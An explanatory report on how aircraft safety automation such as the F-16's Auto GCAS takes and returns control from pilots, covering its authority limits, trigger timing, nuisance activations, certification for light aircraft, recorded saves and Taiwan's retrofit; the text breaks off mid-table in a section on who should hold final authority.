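# Bounded machine authority and handover of control: how aircraft safety systems earn pilots' trust

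## What it means for a machine to take control and give it back

Some safety systems take control of a vehicle from its operator, act for a few seconds and then hand control back. One is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software on US fighter aircraft that steers away from the ground when a crash is imminent and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force has flown it on F-16s since late 2014. In the November 2024 version of its page *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Development took about thirty years, and many fighter pilots opposed the system before it entered service. Whether pilots will trust such a system depends partly on how much it may decide and how it takes and returns control.

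In one rescue, on 5 May 2016 over the southwestern United States, a foreign student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard pulled more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity) in a mock dogfight and blacked out. His F-16 fell from just over 17,000 feet in full afterburner, according to the timeline in The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death*. At 8,760 feet and 652 knots, Auto GCAS took over, rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up. The student woke during the recovery and pulled on the stick too. The aircraft stopped descending at about 4,370 feet, and he flew it home. The episode lasted just under 30 seconds from loss of control to recovery.

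### Why warnings did not prevent these crashes

Had the aircraft hit the ground, the crash would have counted as controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) describe CFIT as a properly working aircraft hitting the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or cannot avoid it in time. The term applies even when the pilot is unconscious, because "controlled" means that the aircraft would still respond to the stick. Such crashes often follow spatial disorientation, in which pilots lose their sense of where they are and how they are moving, or a loss of consciousness caused by a hard turn draining blood from the brain. The student passed out in this second way.

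The Air Force was slow to see how much these crashes mattered. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's Air Force feature on the 2016 rescue, recounts that a version of Auto GCAS worked in the early 1990s, but that the programme then stopped because of data on disorientation crashes. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the study behind that decision and found that it had not compared the number of accidents with the hours flown. He collected the flying hours himself and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to miss the ground or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. Mapes said that Auto GCAS alone addressed more than three quarters of deaths in fighter aircraft. That fraction deserves some caution, because he was campaigning for the system and the article prints none of his data.

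Engineers had tried alarms first. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes one such alarm, the enhanced ground proximity warning system. The system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and gives a caution 40 to 60 seconds before a possible collision, then a stronger warning at 20 to 30 seconds. It can only warn, because it has no authority, meaning the right and the physical ability to command the controls.

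One of the three reasons Lyons and colleagues give for why warnings fell short is that false alarms erode trust. The problem is worse in fighters, because their pilots point them at the ground on purpose, and an alarm that sounded as early as an airliner's would go off during much of their ordinary flying. A warning also needs somebody able to act on it. The student's instructor in effect gave a ground-proximity warning when he radioed "recover" three times, but the student remembers hearing the word only as he regained consciousness.

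Finally, a pilot who is awake may misread a warning or fly the escape manoeuvre incorrectly. Inagaki's example involves a related technology, the collision-avoidance system that advises airline crews to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In July 2002, two aircraft with this system converged over southern Germany. The system advised one crew to descend and the other to climb, but both descended and the aircraft collided.

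These failures are a good argument for letting a machine act, but they don't show how much it should be able to do. Giving it authority also makes false alarms a bigger problem, because a needless takeover is far worse for a pilot than a needless horn.

### Decision space: four limits on a machine's authority

A machine's authority needs limits. This report calls those limits the machine's "decision space", which is not a standard term in the literature. They define the conditions in which the machine may act, the actions it may take, how much control power it has, and the conditions in which it must stop.

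Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set time gap behind the vehicle in front, is a simple example. The low-speed version that Inagaki discusses acts when there is a vehicle to follow. It can speed the car up or slow it down, but it cannot steer. Its braking is limited, in his example to 2.5 metres per second squared, so if the car ahead brakes at 6.0, the driver has to step in. It is harder to decide when the system should stop acting. When the sensor loses the car in front, designers can leave the system active or have it switch to standby. Inagaki finds neither option clearly better, since drivers can lose track of what the system is doing under either design.

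Auto GCAS acts when it predicts an impact with the ground. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, and it stops when the aircraft is clear of the terrain. It cannot move the throttle, and this limit affects when it must act. Kamlet (2016), in *NASA collision avoidance system saves unconscious F-16 Pilot*, reports that the student's aircraft recovered about 3,000 feet above the ground, which is high for this system. The software had to plan for an engine that would stay in full afterburner, so it needed more altitude for the recovery. The student pulled the throttle back himself once he was awake.

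### Sharing control and trading it

A person and a machine can divide a control task in two ways. In sharing, both work on it at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system adds to the driver's own steering. In trading, which is what Auto GCAS does, only one of them is responsible at any given moment, and responsibility passes between them. Each change of responsibility, in either direction, is called a transition of control.

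That is how the system is designed, but in the 2016 recovery the student's pull briefly raised the g load above the system's standard level, so the pilot's input and the machine's both affected the aircraft. Kamlet writes that Auto GCAS "locks the pilot controls" during a recovery, which contradicts The War Zone's account. The War Zone is the better source for this event because it takes its sequence from a description of the cockpit video.

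This kind of overlap did no harm, because the pilot and the machine were both acting to raise the nose. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes what happens when their goals differ. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya unintentionally set the autopilot to go around (abandon the landing and climb). He then decided to land anyway but did not properly cancel the command. He pushed the nose down with one control surface while the autopilot raised it with another, each correcting for the other, until the aircraft stalled and crashed. Both could control the aircraft, and there had been no transition to establish which of them should.

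Transitions also differ in who starts them. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes the Pilot-Activated Recovery System, which lets an F-16 pilot who knows they are disoriented start an automatic recovery by pressing a button. Auto GCAS starts the same kind of recovery without the button, and it also starts the return of control to the pilot. Inagaki imagines a car that uses the torque on the steering wheel to detect that the driver has stopped steering, then hands the task back to keep the driver alert.

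Transitions of control started by a machine are hard to reconcile with an old principle of cockpit design, that the human must remain the final authority over the automation. One response is to define levels of human authority. On Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, the computer gives the person a limited time to veto an action at level 6, and acts first and informs the person afterwards at level 7. Inagaki and two colleagues added level 6.5 for emergencies, at which the computer announces an action to prevent surprise, then carries it out without allowing time for a veto.

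### The Air Force's "seamless" ideal

The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) centers on flexible autonomy, in which control of a function or a whole vehicle passes back and forth between airman and machine as circumstances change. It calls for each transition to be "smooth, simple and seamless". The paper comes from the office of the service's Chief Scientist, then Mica Endsley, and presents that office's views rather than official policy.

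In most cases the airman decides when to hand over. The document allows a machine to take over without being asked when the airman cannot respond, when there is no time for a human decision, or when something as serious as a collision with the ground is imminent. The 2016 dive met all three conditions. Even then, the machine's behaviour should be clear to the airman, and a manual override should be available so that the operator can stop or overrule the machine while it is in control. The same document classes Auto GCAS as "full autonomy", which it defines as leaving the human no ability to intervene, and this is hard to reconcile with the student's pull on the stick.

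"Seamless" is also ambiguous. In the document, a seamless transition depends on shared situation awareness, which means that airman and machine need the same picture of what is going on and of what each will do next. But a transition can also seem seamless because the operator notices nothing, which is dangerous. In 1985 a Boeing 747 near San Francisco lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet with the autopilot on. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, and the crew, busy with the falling airspeed, had no explicit sign of how much it was compensating. According to Inagaki, when the captain disconnected it to fly by hand, not knowing what he was taking over, the aircraft rolled right and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet.

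### Trust, and how well it fits the machine

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines too much or too little, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. It also quotes the most widely used definition at the time, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Lyons and colleagues use a close variant in their study of Auto GCAS test pilots. Their version suits a machine that can seize the controls because it defines trust as the operator's willingness to be vulnerable to what the machine does.

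The student could not trust anything during the dive, because he was unconscious. He had made himself vulnerable to the system earlier, by taking off with it switched on. Even that is weaker evidence of his attitude than it seems, because his squadron's checklist before takeoff includes making sure that Auto GCAS is on, as Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports. A pilot may leave the switch alone out of trust, habit or obedience, so Lee and See's distinction between attitude and behaviour matters when somebody offers usage as proof of trust.

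Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, where people rely on the machine for things it cannot do. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, where people reject a machine that would have helped, as when paper-mill operators refused automated controllers. With Auto GCAS, disuse means a pilot switches the system off. Misuse would mean a pilot flies more aggressively, believing the system will always save the aircraft, which Lyons and colleagues also worry about.

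Calibrating trust involves more than setting one overall level. Lee and See add functional specificity, which is how well a person's trust distinguishes between a machine's functions, and temporal specificity, which is how well it tracks moment-to-moment changes in the machine's capability. A pilot whose trust had both would rely on Auto GCAS to avoid a mountain but not another aircraft.

### Two claims to test

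The first claim is that clear limits make a machine predictable. The argument for it is that an operator can learn a short list of conditions and actions far more easily than an open-ended repertoire. The U.S. Air Force document says that as designers extend a system to cover more situations, people find it harder to understand and predict. It also says that a wider "span of control", its term for the range of tasks a system handles, creates a greater need to keep the airman informed. The claim could fail in cases like the cruise-control example, where either stopping rule is clear on paper but a driver can still be wrong about whether the system is active.

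The second claim is that predictable handover supports trust. Lee and See's review partly supports this, since predictability is part of what they call performance, one of three bases of trust. The other two are process (how the machine works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile, so a predictable handover may not be enough.

Predictable handovers may also lead people to rely on them too much. Inagaki reports an experiment in which twenty students drove with adaptive cruise control for 17 trials each. In the first three, they had to judge without alerts when the car ahead was braking too hard for the system. In the next seven, they received a correct alert to take over every time. In the eleventh, the car ahead braked hard without an alert, and the drivers were significantly late in responding. They had learned to wait for the alert,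 though Inagaki's lecture does not give the size of the delay, and these were students, not trained pilots. A predictable handover can win trust that doesn't match the system's reliability, so a rise in trust alone would not confirm the second claim. Testing it also requires measuring how well trust matches reliability.

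## What Auto GCAS is allowed to do

On the F-16, Auto GCAS may act only to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, and it has only one manoeuvre for doing so. The software calculates throughout a flight whether it needs to intervene, and it nearly always leaves the pilot in control. The FAA VAIL Project writes open-source versions for other aircraft. Its paper, *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, divides such a system into a monitor, which predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and a controller, which flies it away.

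### One cycle, from sensors to pull-up

The monitor first reads the aircraft's position, altitude, speed and attitude (the direction in which the nose and wings point) from GPS and other sensors. An error in these readings makes every later step unreliable. If the attitude reading is wrong, the software could roll an upright aircraft onto its back and pull it into the ground.

The monitor uses that state to predict the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. This requires a model of how fast the aircraft can roll and climb. If the model overestimates these rates, the recovery starts too late, and if it underestimates them, the recovery starts while the pilot still has the situation under control. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap*, rank this modelling as the most critical part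 of the system, above even the navigation sensors.

The monitor has to predict the recovery because fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, so the current path alone is a poor sign of danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the general mathematics and treats Auto GCAS as a case of runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a controller (here the pilot) and changes or replaces its commands when they would break a safety limit. Let x be the aircraft's state and φ(x) its height above the terrain. Then φ(x) ≥ 0 means only that the aircraft has not crashed yet. The state is safe if some control input within the aircraft's limits keeps φ at or above zero from then on. The paper's example of an unsafe state is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time.

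The F-16's designers chose the avoidance maneuver in advance, a standard pull-up. Auto GCAS checks whether that pull-up, flown from the aircraft's current state x, would clear the ground. While it would, the pilot's own commands reach the control surfaces. Just before the pull-up would no longer clear the ground, the system substitutes it for the pilot's commands.

The monitor builds a terrain profile by looking up the ground elevation along the predicted path in a digital map stored on board. If the map omits a hill, Auto GCAS may not take over when the pilot needs it to. It may also take over in clear air if the map shows a hill that doesn't exist.

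Auto GCAS compares the recovery path with the terrain profile and triggers only when the recovery is about to enter a buffer zone above the terrain. The designers set this trigger late, within a "nuisance budget" that they worked out with pilots. They had to limit nuisance activations, which come too early, while still leaving room to recover.

Once triggered, the controller uses the aircraft's attitude to command a roll to wings level and then a 5 g pull-up. The aircraft can still hit the ground despite this maneuver, which LeClair and colleagues call an "unresolved risk of collision." In *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), a simulation study, the software starts the roll and pull-up together at maximum command instead of rolling first, and eases the pitch only to stay within the load limit. This may save time, but pulling while the aircraft is still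 banked bends its path sideways, which a pilot would probably find harder to picture.

The controller uses the same comparison to end the manoeuvre, and returns control to the pilot when the path ahead is clear of terrain. If it does this too early, it may return control to a pilot who is still unconscious.

### The limits on its authority

Auto GCAS can perform only one maneuver, a wings-level pull-up. It never turns to go around a mountain or picks a heading, and it cannot move the throttle. It controls roll and pitch, but under the requirements Shapiro reports, it must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or make the aircraft depart from controlled flight. It must stop when the aircraft is clear of the terrain, when the pilot overrides it, or when it can no longer rely on its data.

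Hobbs and colleagues list situations in which Auto GCAS must not act, including a failed subsystem, air refuelling, landing, low speed and a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which determines when the wing stalls). Outside those situations, the trigger depends on the combination of speed, dive angle, bank, engine setting and the shape of the ground. Clear limits therefore let a pilot know exactly what the aircraft will do in a takeover, but only roughly when it will do it. The designers added a cue to the head-up display to help with the timing.

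### Three principles in order of rank

The designers also ranked three principles, which Lyons and colleagues give as "do no harm", "do not impede" and "avoid collision", in that order. Avoiding collision is the system's purpose, but it makes sense to rank it last because the system protects nobody when it is switched off, and the FAA VAIL Project argues that pilots will switch it off if it keeps interfering. Needless fly-ups can also distract or disorient a pilot and so create a risk of crashing.

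Because "do no harm" comes first, the system has to disable itself when it cannot verify its data. If the attitude reading cannot be verified, for example, the system does nothing, even though the aircraft may be diving at the ground. An unconscious pilot with a failed sensor therefore gets no help. The designers accepted that to keep the system from flying working aircraft into hillsides.

The "do not impede" requirement means the system must wait and then pull up hard. According to Shapiro, pilots must be able to fly low-level missions, attack ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation without the system interfering. The harder the pull-up, the longer the system can wait. Near the bottom of a dive, gravity offsets about one g, so a 5 g pull leaves four to bend the path upward, while a 2 g pull leaves one. At the same speed, the gentler recovery needs roughly three to four times the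 height and must start that much sooner. Fighter pilots are also familiar with a 5 g pull because they train to recover the same way.

Because "avoid collision" ranks last, the designers deliberately leave some crashes uncovered. LeClair and colleagues give the example of an interlock that keeps the system from acting when the landing gear is down. Every normal landing is a descent toward the ground, so a system that tried to prevent crashes on final approach would interrupt ordinary landings.

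### A fixed floor in the F-22, several escape paths in light aircraft

The F-22 has a simpler version. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the pilot sets a minimum altitude and the software treats it as a floor. The F-16 and F-35 versions adjust the recovery altitude to the terrain throughout the flight.

The F-22 version uses a fixed floor. Because the pilot sets the altitude, its interventions are easier to predict, but it leaves more to the pilot, who has to choose a floor that suits the terrain. A floor suited to flight over the sea offers no protection among mountains that rise above it, and one set above the peaks would interfere with flying in the valleys.

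Light aircraft climb poorly, so they need more options than a fighter does. They also fly slowly and can turn tightly. The FAA VAIL Project's designs for slower aircraft therefore have at least three manoeuvres: a wings-level climb and climbing turns to the left and right. The monitor has to predict all of them and then pick one.

The extra paths let the system wait longer. If a climb would no longer clear the ridge but a left turn would still miss it, the system can wait a few more seconds before intervening. In early flight tests, LeClair and colleagues found that to keep nuisance activations low, a light aircraft with several escape paths needs much less g than engineers had assumed. That matters because certified autopilots in these aircraft generally pull less than 2 g.

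### What the extra paths cost

The pilot may also find it harder to predict what the aircraft will do. An F-16 pilot knows that a takeover means wings level and nose up. A light-aircraft pilot in cloud would know only that the aircraft will climb, perhaps while turning, in a direction that depends on terrain the pilot may not be able to see. Predictability also depends on how the software chooses the maneuver. LeClair and colleagues consider a range of methods, including a fixed lookup table, a cost function weighted by the type of mission, and models trained on large data sets. A pilot could in principle learn a lookup table, but would have little chance of predicting what a trained model will choose.

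Choosing among three manoeuvres also adds to the work of certification. The choice takes only a little more processing time, according to the FAA VAIL Project, but testers must show that the software chooses correctly. Besides varying the starting state and the terrain, as they would for a single manoeuvre, they must check the choice in every case, including those where left and right are almost equally good and a small sensor error can change the result. In *Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design*, the FAA VAIL Project estimates that the work of checking a system rises exponentially with its complexity, and recommends that each safety system handle only one kind of threat. Military developers are instead combining protections. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper on flight controls for a test F-16, describes integrated systems that guard against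 collisions with both the ground and other aircraft.

LeClair and colleagues propose a certification route for the smallest class, single-engine piston aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds. Their company, Blackbird Aerospace, wrote the roadmap for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, but it is not FAA policy. In *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, Walsh (2026) reports that US general aviation has about 40 controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accidents in a typical year, roughly half of them fatal.

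The proposal depends on limiting the machine's control power by sending Auto GCAS commands through the aircraft's existing autopilot, which flies only at normal rates whatever command it receives. A single failure could then cause a gentle but incorrect manoeuvre, but it could not drive a control surface to its limit. LeClair and colleagues therefore argue for Design Assurance Level C, well below the Level A that the FAA requires of software whose failure could be catastrophic. They concede that a wrong command at night, in cloud or near the ground could still end in a crash if the pilot did not step in.

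To judge whether the system does more good than harm, they borrow a measure from airliner collision avoidance called the risk ratio:

risk ratio = (collisions outside the system's scope + failed rescues + collisions it causes) ÷ collisions without the system

Suppose 100 aircraft would crash without the system. If, with it, five crash in situations it does not cover, three crash despite a rescue attempt and two crash because of a false takeover, the ratio is 0.10. Any ratio below 1 is an improvement. LeClair and colleagues do not treat the three terms equally. They would tolerate a failed rescue about once in 1,000, because the aircraft was probably going to crash anyway. For takeovers that create a new danger, they set a limit of one per 100,000 flight hours in cruise and one per 10,000 near airports.

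The argument for tolerating failed rescues is reasonable, but it assumes the pilot was not about to recover. LeClair and colleagues therefore require the system to succeed more often than an average pilot would with the same time left. The safety case then depends partly on when the system takes over, because the earlier it acts, the better the pilot's own chances would have been and the more often it must succeed.

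Flight testing cannot establish rates this low. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing fewer than one dangerous takeover in 100,000 hours would therefore take about 300,000 hours without one. Blackbird's test campaign flew 61.3 hours over 53 sorties. The flights recreated real accidents and avoided the terrain, but they also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. LeClair and colleagues therefore call for Monte Carlo testing, in which engineers simulate very large numbers of flights under randomly varied conditions.

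They also rely on precedent, chiefly Garmin's Autoland, which lands a light aircraft automatically in an emergency. Autoland shows that regulators will certify a system that takes over the whole aircraft. It is weaker evidence of how such systems perform, since *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports one recorded activation in a real emergency, which succeeded.

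### The test record and the 98 percent

The military system has a longer record. According to Lockheed Martin, flight tests on an F-16D began in 2009 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Shapiro writes that this phase had covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups "without a single failure" by the time it ended in autumn 2010. By the 3/n rule, that supports a failure rate below about 0.2 percent per fly-up, provided the staged dives resembled real ones. The tests are good evidence that the manoeuvre works once triggered, but weaker evidence of how often the system would miss a real emergency or interrupt normal flying.

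The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, explains the often-quoted figure of 98 percent in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*: CFIT accounts for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, and Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of those, or about 73 percent of all F-16 fatalities. The share of aircraft it can save is much smaller, because CFIT caused only 26 percent of F-16 losses, according to an Air Force estimate reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lyons and colleagues describe the 98 percent as a share of historical incidents that the design should prevent, so it does not mean that a pilot has a 98 percent chance of surviving the next dive.

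### Counting the saves

AFRL credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, the newest government count. Lockheed Martin's November 2024 total, which includes an F-22 rescue, is 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. According to Shapiro, the Air Force had predicted that Auto GCAS would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of the F-16. The system has already saved more pilots than predicted, even without the F-22 rescue.

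How many F-22 rescues belong in the tally is in dispute. Popular Science describes three incidents, all of which the Air Force Safety Center counts as saves:

| Incident | What happened | Lockheed Martin's view |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico, December 2016 | An alert sounded at 1,540 feet and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself | Not a confirmed save |
| Alaska, June 2020 | The system took over with the aircraft inverted and diving at about 600 mph | Confirmed save |
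| Pacific, March 2021 | The system took over at 4,520 feet, 42 degrees nose down, at about 800 mph | Not a confirmed save |

Lockheed Martin says it followed the decision of a Defense Department safety office, which reviewed the mishap reports and pilot interviews and accepted only the Alaska case. The company also lacked the onboard data for the analysis it normally runs on F-16 activations.

The F-22's simpler design makes the dispute harder to settle. An F-16 takes over when its software calculates that the pilot is nearly out of room, but an F-22 takes over when it is heading through a floor that the pilot chose, which may be well above the ground. In the Gulf incident, the aircraft was descending at 9,400 feet per minute and was about ten seconds from the water when the alert came. The Safety Center judged that the pilot was disoriented and would probably have gone through his 1,000-foot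 floor or hit the sea. That may be right, but it is evidence for the value of a warning rather than a takeover. The Pacific case looks stronger, since the aircraft was about six seconds from impact, assuming a straight line and constant speed.

Accident figures also require judgement. The FAA VAIL Project notes that the F-16 had no CFIT accidents in more than eight years after the system arrived. But these crashes are rare, so luck may explain part of that record, and training, missions and flying hours also change over eight years. Nor did every F-16 have the system. Popular Science reported that, as of 2022, it was on about two-thirds of F-16s, all active F-22s and nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As. A fair comparison would use accidents per flying hour in similar aircraft with and without the system.

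The logged rescues make the accident figures more convincing, because Auto GCAS would not have activated if better training had kept pilots out of these dives. Even so, a rescue does not prove that the pilot would otherwise have died. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), an article from Taiwan, describes a pilot who blacked out in a hard turn in December 2025 while flying an F-16V without Auto GCAS. The aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, but he woke after repeated radio calls from his wingman and flew home. If Auto GCAS had been on board and had activated just before he woke, it would have appeared to save his life.

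### Taiwan's retrofit

More air arms are adopting Auto GCAS. The US Navy is set to begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Taiwan's retrofit shows how much the software depends on the rest of the aircraft.

On 6 January 2026, Captain Hsin Po-yi disappeared off Taiwan's east coast in an F-16V, an upgraded version of the old F-16A/B. Two days later, the defence minister told legislators that 139 of the air force's upgraded jets lacked Auto GCAS, while its 66 new Block 70 jets came with it as standard (Chin, 2026, *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems*). He promised to equip the whole fleet by 2027.

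The upgrade had given the F-16Vs new electronics but left their flight controls analogue, and Lockheed Martin designed Auto GCAS for digital controls, so engineers first have to replace the flight-control computer with a hybrid that handles both. By May the air force's deadline was the end of 2028, according to the Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). A defence ministry report in October kept that date, which is two years later than originally planned. The Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) adds that the United States released new flight-control software for joint testing in July and has begun shipping the installation kits.

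Auto GCAS might not have saved Hsin. He had reported a software anomaly and seemed disoriented, and the air force has said that a computer failure could have caused the crash. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned in a NOWnews interview against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. He said the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

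## Choosing the moment of takeover

Auto GCAS has only one manoeuvre, so the main decision left to its designers was when to start it. They based the timing on how late pilots themselves chose to pull up from a dive.

### Why the trigger is a time

Earlier efforts used height above the ground to judge whether a takeover came too early. Lyons and colleagues write that the Auto GCAS programme was unusual in judging this only by time. Height is a poor measure because the height an aircraft needs to recover changes greatly with its speed and dive angle.

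As an illustration, take an aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots). It loses 100 metres of height every second. If it needs one second to roll level, it is 100 metres lower before the pull-up begins. It then pulls 5 g. At this angle gravity offsets about 0.9 g, which leaves 4.1 g, or roughly 40 metres per second squared, to bend the path upward. If the path is an arc of a circle:

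radius = speed² ÷ acceleration = 200² ÷ 40 = 1,000 metres

height lost = radius × (1 − cos 30°) = about 130 metres

The recovery must therefore begin at about 230 metres, plus a margin for errors. A system that acted two seconds earlier would act 200 metres higher, when an alert pilot might still be planning to pull out unaided. The same sums at other speeds show what would happen if designers fixed the trigger at 230 metres:

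| Speed in a 30-degree dive | Height needed to recover | Effect of a trigger fixed at 230 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m/s | About 85 m | Takes over nearly 3 seconds too early |
| 200 m/s | About 230 m | Takes over at the last moment |
| 300 m/s | About 450 m | Takes over too late to avoid the ground |

These estimates are slightly optimistic, since a real aircraft takes a moment to build up to 5 g, but they show why a pilot would find a trigger at a fixed height erratic. A trigger based on time can activate just before the last chance to recover in all three dives, even though the height differs each time.

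### Finding the pilots' own limit

The programme used flight tests to find out when a takeover stops seeming premature to pilots. Pilots flew toward terrain in different conditions and started a manual recovery when they reached their comfort limit. They also rated their anxiety at that moment, which let the researchers check whether a pilot had accidentally pulled up sooner or later than intended.

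The designers needed to know two moments. The tests gave them the first, the point after which pilots no longer regard a recovery as a nuisance. The aircraft's performance determines the second, the last point at which its hardest recovery would just clear the ground. The time between them is the nuisance budget. A takeover during that time comes after the pilot would have pulled up, but early enough to clear the ground.

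Designers have to allow for every error in the system within that time. Suppose the example dive allowed 1.5 seconds, an invented figure. The aircraft would fall 150 metres in that time. If the map and sensors together could be wrong by 50 metres, allowing for the error would take half a second, a third of the time available. If allowing for all the errors took more than 1.5 seconds, the designers would have to accept either some needless takeovers or some crashes.

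Lyons and colleagues do not give the budget in seconds or say how much pilots differed. The differences matter because a limit based on the average pilot would still annoy those who habitually pull up late. The pilots tested were awake and knew that the ground was coming. They were the right group for measuring nuisance because only a conscious pilot can find a takeover annoying.

The researchers found that pilots accept an avoidance manoeuvre if it is "aggressive and timely", meaning that it uses much of the aircraft's available performance and starts late enough to seem necessary but early enough to work. Pilots also add their own safety buffer when they are less sure of the situation, for example in turbulence or poor visibility.

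The aggressive part depends on the aircraft's performance. A fighter and a transport need very different amounts of room to recover, but Lyons and colleagues say the timely part is the same for both once the software has worked out each aircraft's hardest recovery. They report that a single equation can approximate the timely part, but they do not print the equation.

Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, put the criterion into mathematical form. In their version, a recovery is timely if the smallest gap between the aircraft and the terrain exactly equals a buffer chosen in advance:

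minimum of (aircraft altitude − terrain height) = buffer

It is aggressive if at least one control command stays at its maximum allowed value until the aircraft reaches that closest point. This is stricter than what the pilots asked for, and it puts the takeover at the very end of the nuisance budget, where any unexpected error cuts into the buffer. It also depends on where the designers set the maximum. The standard 5 g recovery counts as maximal only because they set the limit there, since the student pilot in the 2016 rescue pulled more than 8 g before he blacked out.

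### The cost of a wrong takeover

A monitor can never be certain that a pilot is in trouble. Decision theory gives a simple rule for acting under that kind of uncertainty. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, meaning that the aircraft will crash unless the machine acts. Let L_false be the loss from a needless takeover, and L_miss the loss from failing to act in a real emergency. Taking over has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false, and leaving the pilot in control has an expected loss of p × L_miss. The machine should take over when the first is no greater than the second, which means when

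p ≥ L_false ÷ (L_false + L_miss)

If a missed rescue is 99 times as bad as a needless takeover, the machine should take over once the probability that the pilot needs rescue reaches 1 percent. A death is far worse than a spoiled practice dive, so the rule seems to favour very early takeovers.

But the rule compares taking over now with never taking over, and a machine can usually check again a fraction of a second later. Waiting adds very little risk until the last moment when the pull-up would still work, and the pilot may pull up in the meantime, making a takeover unnecessary. The rule therefore matters most at the end of the nuisance budget, when the machine can no longer wait.

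L_false includes both the few seconds of interruption and the chance that an annoyed pilot will switch the system off and later crash without it. A designer who counts only the interruption will set the threshold too low.

The pilot's behaviour provides evidence about p. In the version of Auto GCAS that Inagaki describes, the computer first gives a "pull-up" warning and does not intervene if the pilot responds with a hard enough manoeuvre. If the pilot does nothing, they are more likely to be disoriented or unconscious, and an unconscious pilot is unlikely to recover in time. Altunkaya and Özkol cite research in which the total incapacitation after a blackout from high g is given as 28 seconds. The aircraft in the example dive would descend 2,800 metres in that time.

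In their proposal for certifying a version for light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues consider a takeover when the chance of hitting the ground reaches 1 in 1,000. They take that figure from the US Air Force Test Center's definition of high risk and use it only as a hypothetical. Under the cost rule, acting at that probability makes sense if a missed rescue is at least 999 times as bad as a needless takeover. That ratio may hold for a single interruption, but it is harder to defend if the interruptions lead pilots to stop using the system.

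They therefore propose separate limits on nuisance activations. Their goal is no more than one per 1,000 flight hours for aircraft cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain. For aircraft that fly continuously at the lowest clearances in the standards for terrain warnings, they would allow up to one every ten hours. An activation counts as a nuisance only if it is early for a predictable reason and the pilot does not have to intervene to stay safe. They classify takeovers that happen for no obvious reason as more serious.

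### When the machine should have the final say

The cost rule assumes that somebody has already decided to let the machine choose. Inagaki analyzed that decision mathematically, using a case in which both the pilot and the machine can be wrong. An engine-failure alert sounds while an aircraft is accelerating for takeoff. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed known as V1, but should continue if it has reached V1, because the aircraft could run off the end of the runway if the pilot tried to stop that late.

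The sensor may give a false alert. The pilot may judge an alert correct or false, or hesitate. Inagaki considers two policies for a pilot who hesitates: a trustful policy, which assumes that the engine has failed, and a distrustful one, which assumes that it is working. A wrong decision can lead to a needless stop, an overrun, or an emergency landing after a takeoff that should not have happened.

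He then compares the expected loss, given an alert, for an automated system (L_AS), a trustful pilot (L_TP) and a distrustful pilot (L_DP). The result depends on when the alert comes:

| Timing of the alert | Expected losses | Who should have authority |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | L_DP ≤ L_TP ≤ L_AS | The pilot |
| Near V1, but a pilot who does not hesitate can start to stop in time | L_DP ≤ L_TP, with no fixed place for L_AS | It depends |
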